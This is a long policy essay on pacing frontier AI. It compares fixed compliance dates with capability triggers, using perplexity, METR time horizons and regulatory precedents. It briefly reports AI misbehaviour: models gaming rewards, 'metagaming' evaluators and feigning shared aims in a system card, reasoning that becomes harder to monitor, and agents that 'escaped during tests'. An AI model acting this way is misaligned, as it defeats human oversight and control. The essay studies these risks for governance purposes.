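In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Suppose two models read the phrase "interest rates rose again", and before each word they assign these probabilities to the word that actually comes next:

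| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| interest | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| rates | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| rose | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| again | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| All four multiplied together | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Loss | 1.39 | 0.69 |

For n words, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For Model A, the fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, and its inverse is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words, while Model B is as uncertain as someone choosing between two. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

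OpenAI has tracked this loss figure since at least 2019 and now measures it on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these losses are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Because small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability, a limit would have to be set to two or three decimal places.

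Perplexity does not hit a ceiling as quickly as an exam does, and a developer can measure it before later training adds skills. It also captures efficiency improvements that a compute threshold misses. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to compute for that reason, but was not sure it was the right measure for pacing.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own, but sees three drawbacks. The main one is that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's own models show how much that stage can matter:

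| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives the scores for o3 and GPT-4o, and the comparison with GPT-4.5 comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The index is Anthropic's own, so the exact gaps depend on its choice of tests, but the limit would have stopped the stronger model only if a different index reversed the order of the two.

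The second drawback is that a developer could, with almost no effort, alter its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because it can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. iFeng (凤凰网) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents.

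Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If the pattern held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It may not hold, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training, which would raise the figure. But makers of open models can also learn from the outputs of stronger models, and a cap would leave fewer of those to copy, which would lower it.

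Halving the speed would still help people building safeguards a lot, so Kaplan's first objection is a stronger argument against using perplexity alone than against using it at all. He proposes tracking perplexity together with the abilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Any agreement would also need someone to check the figures, and The Rupture Brief notes that the Altman and Brockman essay named no outside verifier. Each company measures its loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company is not comparable with 0.80 at another. Evaluators could test every company's models on the same hidden text, but companies divide text into tokens differently, so the evaluators would have to convert the results to a common unit, such as loss per character.

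Pachocki would let developers pass a limit once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a stated milestone. That may be hard to achieve. According to InfoQ, the safety report on GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning, so its developer was moving away from one possible milestone as its models grew stronger.

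### Why a capability is hard to measure

Tests become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, appeared in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Scores can hardly go above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Once several models are near that limit, the exam cannot show which is stronger or by how much.

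An if-then commitment becomes harder to apply once models pass the test it relies on. A developer can be confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it fails an easy test, but a pass does not show that the model has the ability. The developer then has to build a harder test, perhaps with human volunteers in a laboratory, while the next model is already in training. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted at this stage, when they could no longer rule the danger out. That is the cautious choice, but if every strong model reaches the same uncertain state, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

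The result also depends on how the tester sets up the test. Suppose a model breaks into a system on 5% of its attempts. A tester who runs one attempt will probably see it fail, and may record that it lacks the ability. But an attacker who uses the model for ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 50 has a 92% chance. Better tools, more time to reason and expert instructions can also raise the success rate. OpenAI's description of Astra's abilities includes the phrase "with the right tools and access".

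A capability threshold has to specify the testing budget, the tools and the number of attempts, or two honest testers will reach different answers. Even if the developer classifies a model correctly at release, someone may later find a better way to use it that makes it more dangerous than the developer thought.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, which would make a good result weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Bank examiners did not have this problem with year-2000 tests, because a computer with its clock set forward could not recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examined "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its evaluators will judge it, and whether the model pretended to share its developers' aims.

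Developers have an interest in finding that a model is below a threshold, since a release may be worth billions of dollars. They can choose the test, how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities, and when to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both declared thresholds reached when doing so was somewhat to their disadvantage, so their record is not entirely self-serving. Outsiders still cannot tell how many close cases developers judged to be below the threshold. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access similar to that of its employees, which should help if they can publish what they find.

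The strongest models may also do their most consequential work before release. A developer can use a new model to write code, design experiments and run security tests for months while customers have only the previous one. Checking a threshold at release would be too late to address the risks of that work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power, and having outside evaluators check the numbers.

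Those measures show what is already happening inside a company. To stop a dangerous model before it exists, a developer would have to predict its abilities when training begins. Kaplan considers pretraining loss a good tool for this because researchers can use it to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining. A supervisor could use such a forecast to schedule tests and require safeguards early, then base the final decision on tests of the model itself. But the forecast covers only pretraining, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 arose in later stages of training.

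## Fixed dates and capability triggers compared

In the nine cases, authorities and companies allowed anything from three days to nine years for the work. These were the main deadlines:

| Case | What was due | What started the clock | Time allowed | Did firms meet it? | What followed a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | Critical systems tested by 30 June 1999 | A date everyone knew in advance | Three years from the first warning | 99.1% of banks and thrifts rated satisfactory | Enforcement action against the other 89 |
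| Cloud outsourcing | Compliance with DORA by 17 January 2025 | Signature of the law | 25 months | Many did not; months later, 25% claimed full compliance on technology risk | Lawyers expected action on the most serious gaps first |
| Climate risk | Assessment of material risks by the end of March 2023 | ECB announcement | Five months | Most did | 28 binding decisions and, later, two penalties |
| Quantum computers | Old encryption replaced by 2035 | Official timetables | Nine years from NIST's October 2026 version | Not yet due; 8% of surveyed EU banks had a working roadmap | The dates do not bind private banks |
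| Bank capital | Plan to restore capital | Capital ratio below a threshold | 45 days | Of 569 banks below the threshold, 270 failed and 30 recovered | Stronger sanctions, then closure |
| Software patching | A fix for each flaw | Discovery or listing of the flaw | Three to 60 days, or the next upgrade | New limits bind from 7 December 2026; under the 2021 rule, long-exposed flaws fell by 72% | Under the 2021 rule, disconnection of the machine |
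| AI-enabled attacks on banks | Action plan by 31 October 2026 | ECB letter | 116 days | The ECB has not published a count | No stated penalty |
| EU AI Act | Compliance of listed high-risk systems | Entry into force of the law | 24 months, extended to 40 | Legislators moved the date before it arrived | Not yet due |
| Developers' own thresholds | Safeguards before release or further development | A company's test or forecast | None; the model waits | OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards, but OpenAI's agents had already escaped during tests | The company decides |

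Firms did best when they had to produce something specific that a supervisor could check, and could do most of the work themselves. Year 2000 tests and the ECB's climate assessments both met these conditions. Firms struggled with DORA, partly because they needed their suppliers' agreement, and legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards were late. The size of the penalty seems to have mattered less, since the ECB's largest climate penalty was less than three hours' revenue for the bank it fined. The nine cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most.

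There is much less evidence on capability triggers than on fixed dates. A capital ratio measures a bank's losses, and CISA's deadlines start with individual flaws. Only the developers' frameworks tie duties to what a technology can do in tests, and they are recent and rely on the developers' own judgement. The EU's compute threshold only presumes a level of ability. Comparing the two designs therefore has to rely partly on arithmetic.

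### How quickly AI abilities grow

The best documented growth rate for this arithmetic comes from METR, which pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the model works, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. A model with that horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three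 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

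METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. The horizon therefore tracks ability at one kind of work and does not measure harm, which also depends on who can use a model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

A modest improvement in a model's ability can also sharply increase the harm it can do. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model has to get each one right on the first try. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% would complete it about 72% of the time.

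Some analysts doubt that the fast growth extends beyond the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, but all three focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers.

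These are good reasons not to apply the 3.6-month figure to everything AI does. They apply less to cyberattacks, because an attacker also finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, and developers can train models on tasks of that kind. The figure is a reasonable assumption for the risk the ECB wrote about, though it may be too fast for others.

### How a fixed date goes wrong

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, its growth over t months is:

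growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

The horizon would roughly double in the 116 days that Buch gave banks to write their plans. It would grow 32-fold in 18 months and about 100-fold in 24 months, roughly the time firms had to prepare for DORA.

Suppose an authority decides that banks must finish a set of defences before attackers' models reach eight times today's horizon. An eightfold rise is three doublings, which take 21 months at seven months per doubling, so the authority might sensibly set a deadline 18 months away, leaving a three-month margin. But at 3.6 months per doubling, the rise takes only 10.8 months, and the same deadline comes about seven months too late. By then the models' horizon would be 32 times today's, four times the level the authority was worried about.

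As with Mosca's inequality for encryption, the weak point is the estimate of when the danger arrives. METR's two figures date from March 2025 and November 2026, only about 20 months apart. An authority that used the first figure to set a deadline between those dates would have had good evidence and could still have chosen a bad date.

Individual forecasts have been just as unstable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a mid-January forecast that the longest horizon, then about five hours, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Those tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind, so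 the comparison is loose, but the January forecast may have been closer than it looked in March. An authority that rewrote its deadline after every surprise could therefore overcorrect.

### How a trigger goes wrong

With a capability trigger, nobody has to forecast the date, but firms still need time after the trigger is met. Suppose testers and officials take two months to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and banks then need four months to comply. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows by this factor in those six months:

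2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

The threshold must therefore be below about a third of the dangerous level. If an authority set it at the dangerous level, banks would be exposed for six months.

Two months for detection is not especially slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and an authority would then have to review the result, perhaps hear objections, and announce a decision.

The margin shrinks if progress speeds up. If the horizon doubled every two months instead of every 3.6, it would grow from a third of the dangerous level to the full level in 3.3 months. Banks would still need six months, so they would finish 2.7 months late. At that speed, supervisors would have to set the threshold at an eighth of the dangerous level.

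Such a speed-up is plausible because AI models now do part of the research that produces better models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The plausible range is about 1.3 to three times as fast.

The same assumptions allow a direct comparison between the 18-month deadline and a trigger set just under a third of the dangerous level:

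| Doubling time | Dangerous level reached | Fixed date at 18 months | Banks finish under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Month 21 | 3 months early | Month 15.3, or 5.7 months early |
| 3.6 months | Month 10.8 | 7.2 months late | Month 10.8, just in time |
| 2 months | Month 6 | 12 months late | Month 8.7, or 2.7 months late |

The trigger does better at the two faster rates because its start date depends on how quickly the technology advances. At the slowest rate, it makes banks finish earlier than they need to, but only by a few months.

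An authority could choose an earlier date. A deadline at month ten would protect banks at both of the slower rates, but it would give them no extra time if progress turned out to be slow. The trigger also looks good partly because the example assumes that testers measure the horizon exactly.

### What measurement errors cost

Doubling times are fairly robust, but the horizons are not. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

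At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold increase takes 4.3 months. If testers underestimate models by that factor, most of the six months of warning will pass before they notice that a model has crossed the threshold. An authority could allow for the error by lowering the threshold from a third of the dangerous level to about a seventh, but the duties would then start several months earlier than necessary whenever the measurement was accurate.

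The uncertainty can be larger still for a single model. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range equivalent to about 13 months of progress at the current rate. If a legal duty had started at 20 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether that model had reached it. METR had few long tasks at the time. For its January update, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

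Equal steps on the scale do not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally easy for the models. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold set at a third of the dangerous level could give long warning on one part of the scale and very little on another.

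Better measurement costs money. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours, and their work alone could easily cost more than $1 million. Tasks must get longer as models improve, so the hours needed for the same number of tasks double each time the horizon doubles.

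Prompt corrective action failed for a different reason. A bank's capital falls only after much of the damage is done. Testers can evaluate a new model before it causes harm, but only if they get it early enough and have tasks hard enough to challenge it.

### Running each design in practice

Fixed dates are attractive mainly because firms can plan for them, but that depends on whether the dates hold. In *Compelling Compliance*, Sylvester (2024) cites the REAL ID Act, a 2005 American law on identity documents. Its original compliance deadline passed in 2008, and as of 2024 the latest enforcement date was 7 May 2025. After a few such postponements, a firm may reasonably bet on another.

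A trigger sets no date, but a firm can prepare for it if the authority regularly publishes how far the best models are from the threshold. Developers know their own test results, so they can tell when their models are approaching a threshold. Banks would depend on tests of other companies' models, some of them unreleased, so they would get less notice than the developers whose models created the danger.

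That difference also affects how easily firms can game a trigger. Banks would find it hard to manipulate a trigger based on attackers' models, because they cannot make those models look weaker. A developer runs its own tests, though, and could also release a model just below the threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that fixed thresholds encourage this behaviour, as they did in bank regulation, and that developers would find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold. It proposes an index of how fast the leading developers' models are improving, with requirements that tighten during a surge and relax afterwards. However, a moving threshold would give firms less certainty for planning.

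Fixed dates encourage firms to delay compliance work and lobby for more time. Firms may also rush products onto the market before the rules begin, which the AI Act's exemption for existing systems allows. These tactics require no technical skill, so far more firms can use them than can manipulate the test behind a capability trigger.

A missed date is easier to establish than a crossed capability threshold, because a developer can argue for months about whether its model has reached the threshold. But a clear date does not ensure compliance. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) found that US agencies met only 46 to 51% of the deadlines Congress set them between 1995 and 2014, compared with nearly 80% of those set by courts. Atherley attributes the gap partly to how the law treats the two kinds of deadline. Congress usually cannot sue a late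 agency and has little time to check on it. Courts may also choose more realistic dates, which would explain some of the gap.

These deadlines applied to authorities rather than firms, but a capability trigger would need deadlines for both. If an authority had no deadline for deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold, it could delay the duty indefinitely by not deciding, as the British Treasury has been free to do with critical technology providers.

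**The supervisor's workload.** A common date brings in all the work at once, and there is evidence that authorities make worse decisions when they rush. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. A 1992 law set time limits for these reviews, at first six months for priority drugs and 12 for others, and tied part of the agency's funding to meeting them. Approvals then piled up just before the limits. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

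Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind were 3.27 times as high, and their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

Harder cases may take longer, which could explain some of this. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, and found similar results when they compared the drugs with ones approved after similar review times before the law. The study is still observational, and approving a drug differs from approving a cyber plan. But the ECB also received all its banks' plans at once, and would face a similar temptation if it had to approve them by a set date.

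A trigger that applied to every bank would cause the same rush, and the supervisor would not know when to expect it. The trigger would also require testers to be always available. METR says its capacity is limited and that it does not measure every release. Its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A legal trigger could not have such gaps, because a developer's duties might then depend on whether the testers had time to measure its model.

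### The best case for each

A fixed date is easiest to defend for work that is worth doing regardless of what AI models can do. A bank benefits from a list of its exposed machines, a tested backup and a network divided into parts even if AI progress stops. Finishing such work six months early does little harm, so the authority can set an early date without forecasting AI capabilities. It also needs no capability tests, and its staff can check the work with skills they already have.

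A capability trigger is easiest to defend for measures that are expensive and achieve nothing if the danger doesn't come. An authority could hardly set a date two years ahead for a developer to stop training, or for banks to close some of their online services, without knowing what models would be able to do by then. If the order took effect too early, firms would bear a large cost for nothing, and the authority would find it harder to get them to obey the next one. A measured threshold at least gives firms a reason for the order that they can examine.

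The two sides therefore disagree about how much it costs to act too soon and how far capability measurements can be trusted. Supporters of fixed dates tend to think that most defences cost little compared with the damage and that tests will keep lagging behind the models. Supporters of triggers worry more about burdening firms for years over a danger that may arrive late or in a different form. The same plan can include some measures that suit fixed dates and others that suit triggers.

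### Ways to combine them

The European Commission proposed **a trigger with a backstop date** for the AI Act, although its trigger depended on technical standards and not on capability. With a capability trigger, the backstop protects people if the tests fail. Suppose testers underestimate models' capability by a factor of 2.3, and capability doubles every 3.6 months. With the trigger alone, banks would finish 4.3 months after models reached the dangerous level. A backstop at month 12 would cut that delay to 1.2 months.

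The backstop does not help if progress speeds up, because it is a fixed date based on a forecast. At two months per doubling, models reach the dangerous level in month six, and only the trigger can start the work earlier. If progress speeds up and the tests also fail, neither the trigger nor the backstop will protect anyone in time. Firms may also treat the backstop as the real deadline, and legislators may drop the trigger, as they did with the AI Act.

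A supervisor can impose standing duties and set a deadline that runs from each event, as CISA's patching rule does. Agencies must maintain the staff and procedures to repair flaws at any time, so they need only days to fix a dangerous one. In the example, cutting the compliance time from four months to three days would let the authority raise the threshold from a third of the dangerous level to about two-thirds, with fewer false alarms.

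A trigger with a three-day deadline suits small jobs that recur often, but nobody can replace a payment system in that time, however well prepared they are. A better AI model could also start the countdown on thousands of these deadlines in the same week.

**An early plan with conditional measures.** An authority could ask for plans by a fixed date, as the ECB did, and require each plan to name the measures a bank would take if a published threshold were crossed. The bank would do the slow preparation first, which might include signing supplier contracts, testing the changes and getting its board's approval, and leave only the final step until the threshold was crossed.

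If that preparation cut the time needed after the trigger from four months to one, the total including detection would be three months, and the threshold could rise to just over half the dangerous level. The preparation would also help if progress sped up. If the authority kept the threshold at a third of the dangerous level and the doubling time fell to two months, banks would finish about ten days before the dangerous level was reached, instead of 2.7 months after.

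The benefit of a capability trigger depends on whether banks can carry out the measures they plan. A bank can easily promise to cut off a risky supplier within a month and then find during an emergency that it cannot. Supervisors would have to make banks rehearse the measures, which takes more staff than reading plans. Banks would also need to know which body declares that the threshold has been crossed, and trust it enough to interrupt profitable business when it does.

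**Scheduled reviews of the threshold.** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thresholds must be a compromise between the danger and what can be measured, and must be easy to update. Authorities have often promised to revisit their rules, but have done so less often. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that both committed in advance to reconsider a rule and gathered new evidence to do so. Of 32 reported initiatives, only five did both.

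The most developed example of scheduled review was the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for air pollution. Congress required the agency to review its health standards every five years, but it often ran late and began several reviews only after lawsuits. The reviews still changed policy. Regulators first limited visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as research showed that smaller particles did more harm. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review also encourages research, because scientists and their funders know when regulators will want the results.

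A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100,000-fold between reviews. Even with reviews every six months, it would roughly triple between them. The three to six months that EU legislators have to object to a new compute threshold could last for most of a doubling or longer.

McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why agencies resist regular reviews. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, and an agency that keeps changing its mind may look weak. Some officials told them that writing new rules already stretched their budgets and left no money to re-examine old ones. Firms may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. None of the agencies had been keen to adopt such reviews, and Congress or another outside body had pressed for them in the most prominent programmes.

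All five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. For AI, a testing institute could publish its measurements on a fixed schedule, and a supervisor could decide what firms must do in response. A supervisor reluctant to admit that its threshold was out of date would at least have to explain itself in public. A legislature could also make the threshold tighten automatically if a review is late, so that nobody gains by delaying it.

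Supervisors can also write a threshold that updates automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. At the current doubling time, that would include systems with about a tenth of the best system's time horizon. Like a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run, this definition depends on how a model compares with the leader rather than on how dangerous it is, so a model can stop being covered without becoming any safer. A specialised system could also be dangerous in one field but never score well enough on general tests to be covered.
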